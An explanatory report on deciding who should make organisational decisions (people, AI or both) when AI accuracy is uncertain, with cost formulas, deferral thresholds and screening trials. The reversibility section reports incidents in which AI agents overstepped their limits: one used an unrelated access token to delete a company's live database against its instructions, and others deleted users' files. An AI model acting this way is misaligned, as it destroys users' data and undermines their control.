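# Assigning decisions to AI, to people or to both when the AI's ability is uncertain

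## Who can make a decision, and what is uncertain about the AI?

Organisations use artificial intelligence (AI) to help make decisions such as who gets a loan, which X-ray a doctor should read first, and whether an application meets the rules. For each kind of decision, somebody has to settle whether a person, the AI, or both together will make it. The rule that settles this is called an assignment. Choosing an assignment would be fairly easy if everyone knew how often the person and the AI each get such decisions wrong. People usually have some track record, but an AI often has none on the work in question, or has one from a different task or an earlier version of the software. Not knowing how often the AI errs on the decisions at hand is called capability uncertainty.

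### The possible arrangements

Five arrangements cover most of what organisations do.

- A person decides alone. A landlord meets two prospective tenants and picks one.
- The AI advises and a person decides. A navigation app proposes a route, and the driver takes it or turns off somewhere else. Going against the AI's answer is an override.
- The AI decides and a person reviews its decisions, either all of them or a sample. An email filter moves messages to the junk folder, and every week or so the owner of the mailbox looks through a few of them for anything that shouldn't be there.
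- The AI and a person split the cases. A sorting machine at the post office reads the addresses it can and passes the scrawled ones to a clerk. Passing a single case to a person like this is deferral.
- The AI decides alone. A bank's software approves an ordinary card payment in a second or so, and nobody ever looks at it again.

With both advice and review, a person can see the AI's answer, but the two differ in what happens when the person does nothing. A driver who ignores a navigation app's advice still has to choose a route, whereas someone who never reviews their junk folder lets the spam filter decide alone, without having chosen to.

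A joint team is any arrangement in which a person and an AI both contribute to the same decision, as the driver and the app do. The clerk and the sorting machine are not a joint team, because only one of them decides where each envelope goes. A joint team of one person and one AI is also called a centaur, a word from chess, where human players began pairing with computers in the 1990s.

### From fixed lists to levels of automation

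In 1951 the American psychologist Paul Fitts and colleagues, in a report on air-traffic control, listed what people and machines each do better. They judged people better at noticing faint sights and sounds, recognising patterns, improvising, recalling relevant facts after a long time, reasoning from particular cases to general rules, and exercising judgement. They judged machines better at speed and force, repetitive work, calculation, doing many things at once, and storing information briefly before wiping it. The obvious way to use such a list is to give each job to whichever does it better. The computing pioneer J.C.R. Licklider proposed a similar division in 1960. He wanted people to set goals, form hypotheses and evaluate results, while computers did the routine work in between, as Tong (2026) recounts in *From Augmentation to Symbiosis*.

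In 1978 Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank, who were studying remotely operated undersea vehicles, replaced the choice between person and computer with a scale of ten levels. At the lowest level the person does everything. Halfway up, the computer picks an action and carries it out if the person approves. One level higher, it carries out the action unless the person stops it in time. At the highest level it acts by itself and decides whether to tell anyone. In 2000 Raja Parasuraman, Sheridan and Christopher Wickens pointed out that one level per system is too coarse, because a decision has stages (gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action, carrying it out) and each stage can have its own level. A hospital could let software collect and rank every scan overnight and still leave every diagnosis to a doctor. Tong describes the computer scientist Ben Shneiderman's argument that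 automation and human control can increase together, as in a digital camera, which handles light and steadiness automatically while the photographer keeps control of the picture.

Levels and stages of automation are still useful because they describe how work is divided between people and machines without claiming that either is better at a given task. Lists like Fitts's do make such claims, and they have become dated. Fitts compared people with the machines of his day, and software now does well at several things on the human side of his list, including pattern recognition.

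Newer lists of what people do better than AI go out of date faster. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) includes "genuinely novel problems" among the areas where people keep a decisive advantage. Part of its evidence was ARC-AGI-2, a set of unfamiliar reasoning puzzles on which leading AI systems scored under 5% at its release in 2025. A later test in the same series, ARC-AGI-3, consists of unfamiliar turn-based games whose rules and goals the player has to work out. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model scored 99.9% and that, on 96% of levels, it used fewer actions than the median person tested. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) recommends that when AI is found unable to do a task, people test that task again on each new model.

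### Three sources of capability uncertainty

An organisation may be unsure how accurate an AI is because nobody has tested it on the task, because its accuracy varies between cases that look alike, or because its accuracy is changing.

AI companies publish scores on benchmarks, which are standard sets of test problems, and buyers rely on those scores even though their own mix of problems is different. Gans (2026), in *Artificial Jagged Intelligence*, models the resulting gap in performance and finds that it is predictable. An AI does worse in use than on the benchmark exactly when the organisation's work is weighted more heavily than the benchmark towards tasks the AI handles badly. Suppose an AI errs on 2% of simple forms and 20% of complicated ones. Its error rate is 11% on a benchmark with equal numbers of each, but 0.1 × 2% + 0.9 × 20% = 18.2% in an office where nine forms in ten are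 complicated. In general, if *b* is the share of a task type in the benchmark, *w* its share in the office's work and *e* the AI's error rate on it, the office's error rate exceeds the benchmark's by the sum of (*w* − *b*) × *e* over all types. Gans therefore wants AI providers to report results by category, so that each buyer can apply its own weights.

AI performance varies enough between fields that an overall figure can mislead. In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026), experienced workers rated the answers of 41 language models (the kind of AI behind chatbots) on more than 6,000 text-based job tasks. They accepted 60% of the answers without edits overall, but 49.8% in legal work and 69.0% in installation, maintenance and repair. A law firm that planned around the overall figure would have overestimated the acceptance rate for legal work by about ten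 percentage points.

Even a test on the right task gives only an average, and the cases an AI gets wrong may not look harder than the rest. The best-known demonstration is a 2023 experiment at Boston Consulting Group, a management consultancy. Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, randomly assigned 758 of the firm's consultants to work without AI, with GPT-4 (then OpenAI's best model), or with GPT-4 and a short training in how to prompt it. Of these consultants, 385 worked on 18 tasks related to launching a new shoe, from brainstorming ideas to drafting a press release. Those with GPT-4 completed 12.2% more tasks and worked 25.1% faster, and human graders marked their answers 32% higher on average.

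The other 373 consultants worked on a business case, using a spreadsheet and some interviews to tell a chief executive which brand had the most potential for growth. The spreadsheet looked complete, but details in the interviews changed the answer. Without AI, 84.5% of the consultants picked the right brand, compared with 70.6% of those with GPT-4 and only 60% of those with GPT-4 plus the training. Graders who did not know the right answer still found the AI users' recommendations more coherent and persuasive, including the wrong ones.

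The experiment by Dell'Acqua and colleagues shows that skilled people, working in their own field, often failed to notice when they had moved from work GPT-4 did well to work it did badly. The researchers call the irregular boundary between the two the "jagged frontier". They designed the brand case to be hard for GPT-4 and adjusted it over several rounds of pretesting, so the experiment cannot show how common such cases are in consultants' usual work.

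Models much newer than GPT-4 still have uneven abilities. On *HumanSightBench* (2026), a collection of visual tasks that people find easy, GPT-6 Astra scored 83.4% on telling fine details apart and 31.7% on "grounding", which usually means matching a description to the right place in a picture. *An Exam for Active Observers* (Zhang, Tao and colleagues, 2026) tested people and models on tasks that require looking back and forth, such as following a rope through all its crossings. Three people averaged 96.1%, while the best of six models, GPT-5.5, scored 10.6%. Agents that could write their own image-analysis code scored between 24.7% and 50.6%. Those models came before GPT-6 Astra, so the gap may have narrowed since.

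Small changes to a task can also make an AI perform worse. *AgentPerturb* (2026) tested ten leading models on 25 tasks from each of two benchmarks for AI agents, which are systems that carry out a job in many steps. It then tested them on altered copies of the tasks, each changed in one respect. Every model did worse on the altered copies in both benchmarks. Robustness on one benchmark also did not carry over to the other. Kimi-K3 held up best on one but ranked only in the middle on the other.

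People are also better at some tasks than others, so Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, measure a model against the human pattern. For each task, they calculate how many standard deviations the model is above or below the human average, and they define the model's jaggedness as the spread of those numbers. In their illustration, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro is 1.99 standard deviations above the expert average in competition mathematics and 1.02 below the human average in visual puzzles, a spread of 1.50. Its successor, Gemini 3 Pro, is above average in both, by 2.29 and 0.47, and the spread falls to 0.91. Two tasks are far too few to establish a trend.

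The definition helps to explain why experience with people is a poor guide to what AI can do. A manager who sees a colleague solve hard mathematics can safely assume that the colleague can read a clock. In 2025, the same assumption was wrong for AI. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) describes a gold-medal score by AI at the International Mathematical Olympiad, but also a clock-reading test on which the best model got 50.1% right and people got 90.1%.

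Some evidence suggests that AI performance changes gradually. Mertens and colleagues found that AI success on job tasks fell by only about 6.6 percentage points when a task took a person ten times as long, and that newer models improved on short and long tasks alike. Their data end in late 2025 and are averages over whole fields of work, which can change smoothly even when performance on individual cases within a field is very uneven. An organisation can perhaps expect few sudden jumps in the overall quality of AI text work, but this doesn't assure it that AI will handle a particular case well.

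An AI can make the same mistake consistently, and its accuracy can change without notice. Simpson, Kozak and Doake (2026), in *Confidently Wrong*, tested language models on eligibility rules of the form "A is required unless B applies, unless C overrides B". On 43 cases with simpler rules, leading models made no mistakes. On 68 cases with nested exceptions, in March 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 got seven wrong, each time rejecting an applicant who qualified. The researchers gave the model those seven cases ten times each, and it was wrong all 70 times, so asking again would not have revealed the errors. By April the error rate on the same set had dropped from about 10% to 1.5%, under the same model name and with no announcement. Simpson and colleagues work for Aethis, a company whose rule-checking software competes with language models, so they had a reason to look for such failures,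 but they have published their test cases and code.

This is an example of drift, a change over time in the accuracy of the AI or the person, or in the cases they face. Here the AI improved, and such improvements can be large. On OSWorld, a test of everyday computer tasks, Stanford HAI reports a rise from roughly 12% to 66.3%. An organisation that relies on an old test result may be giving people work that the AI now does well. If an update made the AI worse, an organisation relying on the old result would trust the AI too much.

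### Synergy and augmentation

Combining a person with an AI is a natural response to all this doubt, and whether it helps depends on the comparison. A joint team achieves synergy when it does better than both the person alone and the AI alone. Many papers call this complementarity. Augmentation asks for less: the team does better than the person alone, though perhaps worse than the AI alone. Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026), in *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, write the stricter test as an inequality,

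*L*(team) < min{*L*(person), *L*(AI)},

where *L* is the loss, for instance the share of wrong answers. Augmentation requires only *L*(team) < *L*(person).

Suppose a clerk files 80% of invoices under the right heading, an AI files 90% correctly, and the clerk with the AI's advice files 86% correctly. The losses are 20%, 10% and 14%. The combination shows augmentation because its loss is lower than the clerk's, but not synergy, because its loss is higher than the AI's. It gives the firm six more correct invoices in every hundred than the clerk alone would, but four fewer than the AI alone would if the firm could leave the job to it. Margondai and colleagues report that in experiments simple combinations often perform worse than the stronger partner.

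With GPT-4, the consultants achieved augmentation on the shoe tasks but not on the brand case. The experiment cannot show whether there was also synergy on the shoe tasks, because no group consisted of GPT-4 working alone.

Synergy is also a relative standard, as Ferrario and colleagues stress. A person who is right 50% of the time and an AI that is right 55% of the time achieve it if they are right 58% of the time together, but few people would want that team to decide anything important. People also can't observe synergy while the work is going on, because the firm can compute its three percentages only for invoices whose correct heading it already knows.

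## How do error rates and error costs decide who should act?

Synergy and augmentation compare how often a person, an AI and a joint team are wrong. An organisation also pays for every decision it makes, and some wrong decisions do far more damage than others. The usual way to put these together is to choose the arrangement with the lowest expected cost, which is the average cost per case over many cases:

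*C* = *c* + *e* × *L*

Here *c* is the cost of making the decision, *e* is the error rate, and *L* is the error cost, the loss from one wrong decision.

### A permit office

A hypothetical office decides 10,000 permit applications a year. A clerk costs 12 per case, in whatever currency, and gets 6% of cases wrong. An AI costs 0.10 per case and gets 4% wrong. A wrong decision costs 200 on average, for instance in appeals and compensation. The expected cost per case is therefore 12 + 0.06 × 200 = 24 for the clerk and 0.10 + 0.04 × 200 = 8.10 for the AI, or 240,000 and 81,000 a year.

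The AI is both cheaper and more accurate here, so nobody needs a formula to choose it. The formula is more useful for finding out how bad the AI would have to be before the office should prefer the clerk. Setting the two expected costs equal gives the AI's break-even error rate:

*e*(break-even) = *e*(person) + (*c*(person) − *c*(AI)) / *L* = 6% + 11.90 / 200 = 11.95%

The AI could make almost twice as many mistakes as the clerk and still be the better choice, because the clerk's time costs much more.

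A price of 0.10 is realistic for current models. In *Artificial Effort* (2026), GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro got 82.5% of a set of tasks right for less than $0.25 per task, and the smaller Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite got 78% right for $0.03. We can also use the expected-cost rule to choose between these models. The larger ones cost at most $0.22 more per task and make 4.5 fewer mistakes per hundred tasks, so they are worth the extra money once a mistake costs more than about $5.

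*Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (2026), a comparison of how people and language models interpret the word "they", says that AI prices may be artificially low because AI companies sell their services at a considerable loss. This hardly matters for the permit office, because even if the AI's price rose tenfold to 1.00, the break-even error rate would fall only to 11.5%.

Leaving out the error cost matters much more. *From Hype to ROI* (2026) models AI use in computer security work and assumes that the operator notices every wrong answer and redoes the task, so the only loss is working time. A mistake in the permit office would then cost about 12 instead of 200, and the AI's expected cost would be 0.58 per case plus the time spent checking, but only if someone catches every mistake.

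### What high stakes change

Now suppose that a wrong decision costs 2,000. The table adds a less accurate AI for comparison.

| Expected cost per case | Error cost 200 | Error cost 2,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Clerk, wrong in 6% | 24.00 | 132.00 |
| AI, wrong in 4% | 8.10 | 80.10 |
| AI, wrong in 8% | 16.10 | 160.10 |
| Break-even error rate for the AI | 11.95% | 6.6% |

As the error cost rises, the difference in price matters less and the break-even rate approaches the clerk's own error rate, so high stakes favour whoever makes fewer mistakes. With the original AI, which errs in 4% of cases, raising the stakes increases the AI's advantage over the clerk from 15.90 per case to 51.90. With the AI that errs in 8% of cases, the office should switch to the clerk once a mistake costs more than 11.90 / 0.02 = 595. High stakes are a good reason to have a person decide only if something else is also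 true, such as that the person makes fewer mistakes.

Ahsen, Ayvaci and colleagues (2025), in *Economics of AI and human task sharing for decision making*, found the same pattern in a model of breast cancer screening in the United States. They compared radiologists alone, AI alone, and sharing the work, with the AI clearing low-risk scans and radiologists reading the rest. When they raised the cost of lawsuits over missed cancers, sharing was the best choice less often, while AI alone and radiologists alone were each best over a wider range of accuracy levels.

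They also considered what happens if courts punish a machine's mistake more heavily than a person's. In the permit office, if a clerk's mistake still cost 200 but an AI's mistake cost more than about 600, the clerk would be cheaper despite making more mistakes.

### False alarms and misses

A single error cost is too crude when the two kinds of error have different consequences. The office can instead multiply the rate of each kind by its cost and add the results. Both rates have to be shares of all cases, so that a high-cost but rare error doesn't get too much weight.

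Ahsen and colleagues estimate that a missed cancer costs the healthcare organisation at least $756,156 and a false alarm at least $1,224 in follow-up tests. On those minimum figures, a miss is over 600 times as expensive, but only about 127 women in 100,000 have a cancer to miss. Radiologists who miss 14.4% of cancers and wrongly flag 9.5% of healthy women therefore cost about $138 per scan in misses and $116 per scan in false alarms. An AI that halved the misses and doubled the false alarms would raise the total cost, because it would save about $69 per scan in misses but add about $116 in false alarms.

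*AI vs. Human Moderators* (Levi, Levi and colleagues, 2025) compared the errors and costs of people and AI in identifying content that some advertisers want to avoid, using the same 1,500 social media videos. Professional reviewers cost $974 in total and Google's Gemini-2.0-Flash cost $56. The published rates imply that the reviewers missed about 25 of the 823 unsuitable videos and wrongly flagged about 13 suitable ones, while Gemini missed about 19 and wrongly flagged about 154.

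If every mistake cost the same, Gemini would be the better choice only if each cost less than about $7. If a false alarm cost $20, Gemini would be better only if a miss cost more than about $320. The $320 figure is rough because it depends on a difference of six videos, calculated from rounded percentages. The comparison also favours the reviewers, because the answer key came from their own labels, corrected by a senior colleague. Levi and colleagues work for Zefr, a company in this business, and the model they tested has had several successors.

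### A test in breast screening

The fullest evidence comes from a Swedish trial and a British cost study built on it. In *Artificial intelligence for breast cancer detection in screening mammography in Sweden* (Dembrower, Crippa and colleagues, 2023), two radiologists and an AI independently read the scans of 55,581 women. If any of the three flagged a scan, two radiologists discussed it and decided whether to recall the woman for more tests. The researchers could then work out what each combination of the three readers would have found.

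In *Economic evaluation of artificial intelligence for cancer detection*, Hill and Roadevin (2026) put those results into a simulation of the UK programme, where two people normally read each scan. They measured health in quality-adjusted life years (QALYs), where one QALY is a year in full health. The counts in the table come from Dembrower and colleagues. The costs and health gains come from Hill and Roadevin and are given per woman invited, relative to two radiologists.

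| First readers | Cancers found | Recalled without cancer | Change in lifetime cost | Change in QALYs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two radiologists | 250 | 1,379 | – | – |
| One radiologist and AI | 261 | 1,295 | −£31.07 | +0.00019 |
| AI alone | 246 | 615 | −£159.55 | +0.00009 |
| Two radiologists and AI | 269 | 1,447 | +£72.79 | +0.00023 |

The AI alone found four fewer cancers than two radiologists, a difference that could easily be chance, and led to 764 fewer needless recalls. Judged on errors alone, two radiologists would be the better choice if missing a cancer were more than 191 times as bad as a needless recall. The American figures above put the ratio higher than that, so the choice also depends on the cost of reading. Hill and Roadevin put one human reading at £25.11 and the AI at £5.91 per scan, of which only £2.02 is the licence fee. The rest pays for computing, governance and staff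 to oversee the system.

They valued a QALY at £20,000, as UK health authorities do, and found that AI alone was the best value, at about £161 per woman better than current practice. Only £1.80 of that comes from better health, and the rest is money saved. The health effect is very uncertain and could be a loss of up to 0.00077 QALYs, but that loss would be valued at only £15.40, far less than the savings. Two radiologists plus AI prevented the most deaths, at a cost of £317,423 per QALY.

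One reason for caution is that the AI acted alone only when it cleared scans, which it did for 94% of them. Radiologists discussed every scan it flagged, nearly 6% of the total, before anyone was recalled. Another reason is that Hill and Roadevin's simulation has AI alone finding slightly more cancers than two radiologists, although in the trial it found slightly fewer. They applied the trial results separately by age and breast density, which may explain the difference.

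The ranking can also change with the AI and the country. *Cost Effectiveness Analysis of an AI-Assisted Breast Cancer Screening Programme in Singapore* found that AI-assisted reading was the best value. AI alone missed fewer cancers than conventional double reading (85 against 144), but it raised 4,097 false alarms and cost 1.35 million Singapore dollars more.

Ahsen and colleagues found that sharing the scans between AI and radiologists was cheapest. It cut the cost per scan from $497.92 for radiologists alone to $343.69 under their lower cost estimates, and from $553.10 to $456.53 under their higher ones. Their algorithms came from a contest that ran from 2016 to 2017, according to The ASCO Post's *Collaborative Strategy Involving AI Human Task Sharing Could Help Minimize Mammogram Costs*, and none of them beat the radiologists. The result is therefore a poor guide to today's AI, but the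 idea of sharing cases is much older and still useful.

### Chow's rule

In 1970 C.K. Chow, who worked on machines that recognise patterns such as printed characters, published a rule for when a machine should decline to answer. *A Connection Between Learning to Reject and Bhattacharyya Divergences* (2025) gives a general form of the rule, in which the machine passes a case on when the expected loss from answering equals or exceeds the cost of passing it on.

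In the permit office, passing a case to the clerk costs 24, made up of 12 for the clerk's time and 12 for the clerk's expected mistakes. If the AI is right with probability *q*, accepting its answer has an expected loss of (1 − *q*) × 200. The two are equal when 1 − *q* = 24/200 = 12%, so the AI should decide the cases in which it is more than 88% confident and pass on the others. (The AI's own 0.10 drops out, because the office has already spent it by the time it knows the AI's confidence.)

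At an error cost of 2,000, the threshold rises to 93.4%. It never goes above 94%, however high the error cost, because the clerk is right only 94% of the time. If the AI is 95% sure about a case, passing it to the clerk would make a mistake more likely.

Suppose the AI is above the 88% threshold in 9,000 cases, where it errs 2% of the time, and below it in the other 1,000, where it errs 22% of the time. Its overall error rate is still 4%. If the clerk takes those 1,000 cases, the office pays 1,000 for the AI, 36,000 for the AI's remaining mistakes and 24,000 for the clerk's cases. The total is 61,000, compared with 81,000 for the AI alone. *Cost of postselection in decision theory* (2015) explains that passing on more cases would prevent fewer and fewer mistakes per case, because the least certain cases go first.

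When the two possible errors have different costs, the AI needs a separate confidence threshold for each decision. Suppose wrongly granting a permit costs 300, wrongly refusing one costs 100, and the clerk makes both mistakes equally often, so that passing a case to the clerk still costs 24. The AI should then grant a permit only if it is more than 1 − 24/300 = 92% sure that the applicant qualifies, and refuse one only if it is more than 1 − 24/100 = 76% sure that the applicant does not.

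### Where the assumptions can fail

No office knows that its AI errs in exactly 4% of cases, but often it doesn't need to. If an error costs 200, the office only has to know whether the rate is below about 12%. If it is unsure, it can use the average of the possible rates, weighted by how likely each one is. A later section covers how many test cases it takes to tell whether the rate is below the threshold.

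Suppose there is an 80% chance that the AI errs in 4% of cases and a 20% chance that it errs in 20%. Its average error rate is then 7.2%. If each error costs 200, the AI is still cheaper than the clerk, at 14.50 per case against 24, but if each error costs 2,000, it is more expensive, at 144.10 against 132. Uncertainty about the AI's ability can therefore be a good reason to give a high-stakes decision to a person, even when the AI is probably more accurate. Averages are a poor guide, though, when a single run of mistakes could cause irreversible losses.

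Chow's rule needs calibrated probabilities, meaning that 88% of the cases an AI rates 88% likely should turn out true. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) argues that these probabilities can't be known exactly in practice, and *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that the rule is no longer optimal when the probabilities are wrong.

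Confident mistakes are the main danger, because they never reach the clerk. *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026) compared programs trained to detect hate speech on TikTok. When people had labelled the training examples, the programs were more than 90% confident in 2–14% of their mistakes. When language models had done the labelling, the share was 11–30% with one model and 21–39% with another.

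The office can avoid much of this problem. As *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out, the rule only requires knowing which side of the threshold a case falls on, so it makes no difference whether the AI is 90% or 96% sure. The office can take past cases with known outcomes, sort them by the AI's stated confidence, and find the point above which fewer than 12% of answers are wrong at every confidence level. It then has to repeat this with new cases. Dembrower and colleagues used older scans to set their AI's threshold, aiming to find 2% more cancers than two radiologists would. In use, one radiologist plus AI found 4% more, but another threshold set this way might fall short of its target.

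The 88% threshold assumes the clerk gets 6% of cases wrong, however hard the cases are. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) notes that methods for dividing cases between people and AI typically assume a fixed human accuracy. But applications that are hard for the AI may also be hard for the clerk. In the example with 1,000 difficult cases, if the clerk got more than 16% of them wrong, the office would do better to leave them all with the AI.

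In the Swedish trial, at least, people and AI often failed on different scans. The AI flagged 19 cancers that both radiologists had missed, and at least one radiologist flagged 23 that the AI had missed. An office can check whether its own staff and AI differ in this way by measuring the clerk's error rate on the cases the AI hands over. Some deferral systems learn from such data which cases people handle better.

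Comparing the costs of errors requires putting them on one scale, but some losses are hard to express in money, and an organisation may count only the ones it pays for itself. Ahsen and colleagues price a missed cancer by the expected cost of a lawsuit, which leaves out most of what the patient loses. Hill and Roadevin include the patient's health, but their result depends on the value assigned to a year of healthy life.

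An organisation that can't agree on a price can instead calculate the price at which its choice would change. In Hill and Roadevin's simulation, keeping one radiologist alongside the AI, rather than using AI alone, prevents 29 deaths from breast cancer per 100,000 women and costs £12.8 million more. To justify that on health grounds, the health service would have to value a QALY at about £1.3 million, roughly 64 times the figure it uses now.

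## Why does it matter whether a mistake can be undone?

So far we have assumed that each of the permit office's mistakes has a fixed cost. In practice, the cost depends on how soon the mistake is corrected. If the office wrongly refuses a café its permit and corrects this within a week, the owner loses a few days' trade. If nobody notices for a year, the owner may have given up the lease.

Reversibility is how fully, quickly and cheaply people can undo the effects of a decision. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *Intelligent AI Delegation*, count drafting an email as reversible, but sending one, making a financial trade or deleting a database as irreversible. Many cases are less clear. Sunstein (2008), in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm*, points out that any loss is irreversible in a sense, because time runs only one way. *Adding important nuances to "preserve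 option value" arguments* treats reversibility as a matter of degree that depends on how much the effects would fade by themselves and how much people could reverse them if they tried.

### The effective cost of an error

To put a number on reversibility, an organisation has to know how likely someone is to notice a mistake in time, what it costs to repair, and what stays lost after the repair. The effective cost of an error is then

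*p* × *r* + (1 − *p*) × *L*

where *p* is the chance of catching the mistake in time, *r* is the cost of putting it right (including anything that stays lost), and *L* is the full loss if nobody catches it.

Suppose a wrong permit decision costs 2,000 if it stands, but appeals catch 90% of mistakes and each correction costs 50. A mistake then costs 0.9 × 50 + 0.1 × 2,000 = 245 on average. This can change who should decide. When a mistake costs 2,000, a clerk who errs in 6% of cases is a better choice than an AI that errs in 8%. When it costs 245, the AI is the better choice, because it costs 19.70 per case and the clerk costs 26.70.

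Most of the 245 comes from mistakes that nobody catches. Halving the repair cost would only reduce it to 222.50, while halving the share of missed mistakes would reduce it to 147.50. Losses that remain after a repair also add to the cost. If each applicant loses 300 in trade while waiting for the appeal, the effective cost rises to 0.9 × 350 + 200 = 515, and the AI is only slightly cheaper than the clerk.

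An appeals window also works better for wrong refusals than for wrong approvals, because people appeal when the office wrongly refuses them a permit but rarely when it wrongly grants them one. If the window catches 90% of wrong refusals but only 20% of wrong approvals, a wrong approval has an effective cost of 1,610. If both mistakes are equally common, the average effective cost of a mistake is about 928, and the office should return the decisions to the clerk.

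### Errors that come together

An AI that decides 10,000 cases a year, with an independent 4% chance of error in each, makes about 400 mistakes a year, with a standard deviation of √(10,000 × 0.04 × 0.96) ≈ 20. A second AI usually makes no mistakes, but each year it has a 4% chance of a fault that makes every decision wrong. It also averages 400 mistakes a year, but it makes 10,000 in a bad year and none in the others. If no mistakes are undone, a bad year costs 20 million, compared with about 800,000 in a typical year for the first AI.

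Mistakes that happen together can also raise the average cost, because they overwhelm the people who correct them. Suppose the appeals staff can correct 1,000 decisions a year. They can handle 400 scattered mistakes, which cost the office 400 × 245 = 98,000. In a year when every decision is wrong, at least 9,000 mistakes stand, and the cost is 1,000 × 50 + 9,000 × 2,000 = 18.05 million. Averaged over good and bad years, the cost is 722,000 a year, more than seven times the cost of the scattered mistakes.

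Staff would probably notice such a complete failure within days, after the AI had decided only a few hundred cases. A fault that affects one type of application could go on much longer. This might happen if the AI repeats its mistakes, as Claude Opus 4.6 did when Simpson and colleagues gave it eligibility cases and it got the same seven wrong every time they asked.

People make shared mistakes too. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) describes an experiment by Knight and Leveson in which 27 independently written programs failed on the same inputs far more often than chance would predict. Even so, twenty copies of one model are more likely to go wrong in the same places than twenty clerks, who at least have different habits.

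The same problem arises when one AI checks another. Ghanem gives the chance that a mistake gets past both as

average error rate × average miss rate + covariance

where the covariance is positive if the two tend to fail on the same cases. Suppose the permit AI errs in 4% of cases and a second AI misses 10% of mistakes in general. If their failures are independent, 0.4% of all decisions are wrong and get through, or 40 a year. If the second AI misses half of the mistakes that the first one actually makes, 200 get through. Ghanem cites research in which language models' errors became more alike as the models became more capable, so a second model may offer less protection than its own test results suggest.

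### Two cases from 2026

In April 2026 an AI agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company that makes software car rental firms use to manage bookings. Its founder, Jer Crane, gives his account in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. The agent, the coding tool Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, was working in a test environment when it ran into a problem with a login credential. It found an access token in an unrelated file and used it to delete a storage volume that held the live data at Railway, the company's hosting provider. The deletion took nine seconds, needed no confirmation, and removed the backups that Railway kept on the same volume. Crane's most recent other backup was three months old.

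Crane noticed the deletion and contacted Railway within ten minutes, but more than 30 hours later Railway still could not say whether it could recover the data. Crane spent the Saturday helping rental firms reconstruct their bookings from payment records, calendars and emails, while their customers were arriving to collect cars. Railway later restored the data, apparently in full, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026). The working time was still lost, and PocketOS had no way of knowing beforehand that the data could be recovered.

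Railway already had a safeguard against such mistakes, but only on its website. People who deleted a volume there had 48 hours to undo it, according to Railway's own account, Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. The agent used the API, the interface through which programs give commands, where deletion was immediate.

The other case involved a cryptocurrency-trading agent called Lobstar Wilde, which in February 2026 gave a stranger its entire holding of a token that shared its name. Its developer, Nik Pash, writing as pashpashpash in *My lobster lost $450,000 this weekend*, says that the agent meant to send about $300 worth to someone who had asked for help with medical costs. It bought the tokens, checked its balance and sent everything in the wallet. The wallet already held 52 million tokens that the agent had lost track of when its session was reset,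 so the gift was worth roughly $450,000 at the market price.

Nobody could cancel the transfer, because blockchain transactions are irreversible, according to the OECD's *AI Trading Bot Accidentally Transfers Entire Crypto Holdings Due to Misinterpretation* (2026). Whale Alert's *AI trading bot Lobstar Wilde accidentally sent ~53M LOBSTAR* (2026) reports that the recipient sold part of the tokens for only about $40,000, so the real loss may have been well below the market price.

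Both cases show how much can go wrong in one step when an agent has more access than its task requires. They can't be used to estimate how often agents make such mistakes, because news outlets don't report on agents that delete nothing.

### Making decisions easier to undo

An organisation can often make a decision more reversible without changing who makes it. Some of the common ways are:

- Drafts. The AI prepares a decision, and nothing happens until a person releases it. Railway's website collects proposed changes in this way, so that a customer can look through them and discard some before the rest take effect.
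- Delays. The decision takes effect only after a set time. A week after the PocketOS deletion, Railway's *Changelog #0288* (2026) announced that deletions through the API would now also be reversible for 48 hours.
- Spending caps. The AI can't commit more than a fixed amount. A limit of $500 per transfer would have allowed Lobstar Wilde's intended gift and blocked the one it made.
- Staged release. The AI starts with a small share of the cases and gets more if the results are good. If the permit office gives it 200 applications in the first month, even a complete failure produces at most 200 wrong decisions.
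- Backups. Someone keeps a copy from which to restore what the AI changes or deletes. In November 2026, Claude deleted a law professor's syllabus and a year of lecture notes after a request to renumber pages. The professor recovered them only because Dropbox kept earlier versions where Claude couldn't reach them, according to Cross (2026), in *Claude Deleted Files Including a Professor's Law Notes*.

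These measures affect different parts of the formula. Drafts and delays raise the chance of catching a mistake, backups make repair easier, and caps limit the full loss. Staged release limits how many mistakes can happen at once. But a delay only helps if someone checks the decision during it. Crane knew about the deletion almost at once, but nothing alerts people to a wrongly granted permit, so a two-week waiting period would achieve little unless neighbours or staff had a reason to examine the permit.

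The formula also shows how much a safeguard is worth. For the AI that errs in 4% of cases, the appeals window lowers the expected cost of errors from 80 to 9.80 per case. The window is therefore worth running if it costs no more than 70.20 per case, including the cost to applicants of any delay.

Written instructions are a weaker safeguard. Crane says that PocketOS's agent had instructions not to run destructive commands unless the user asked for them. Cross reports that in September 2026 another agent deleted about 48,000 project files in 103 seconds, although its user had told it to change only a test copy. Crane argues that the limits have to be built into the systems an agent works through, for example with access tokens that permit only certain actions. The token in the PocketOS case was meant for managing web addresses, but it also let the agent delete databases.

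### The value of waiting

Some decisions can't be made reversible. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, studied such choices in economics. A typical example is whether to clear a forest for farming when nobody yet knows how valuable the forest is. An owner who waits can still clear the forest later, but clearing it now is permanent. An ordinary cost-benefit analysis ignores this difference because it compares the average benefits of clearing and preserving.

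Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, expresses the value of waiting as

E[max(*A*, *B*)] − max(E[*A*], E[*B*])

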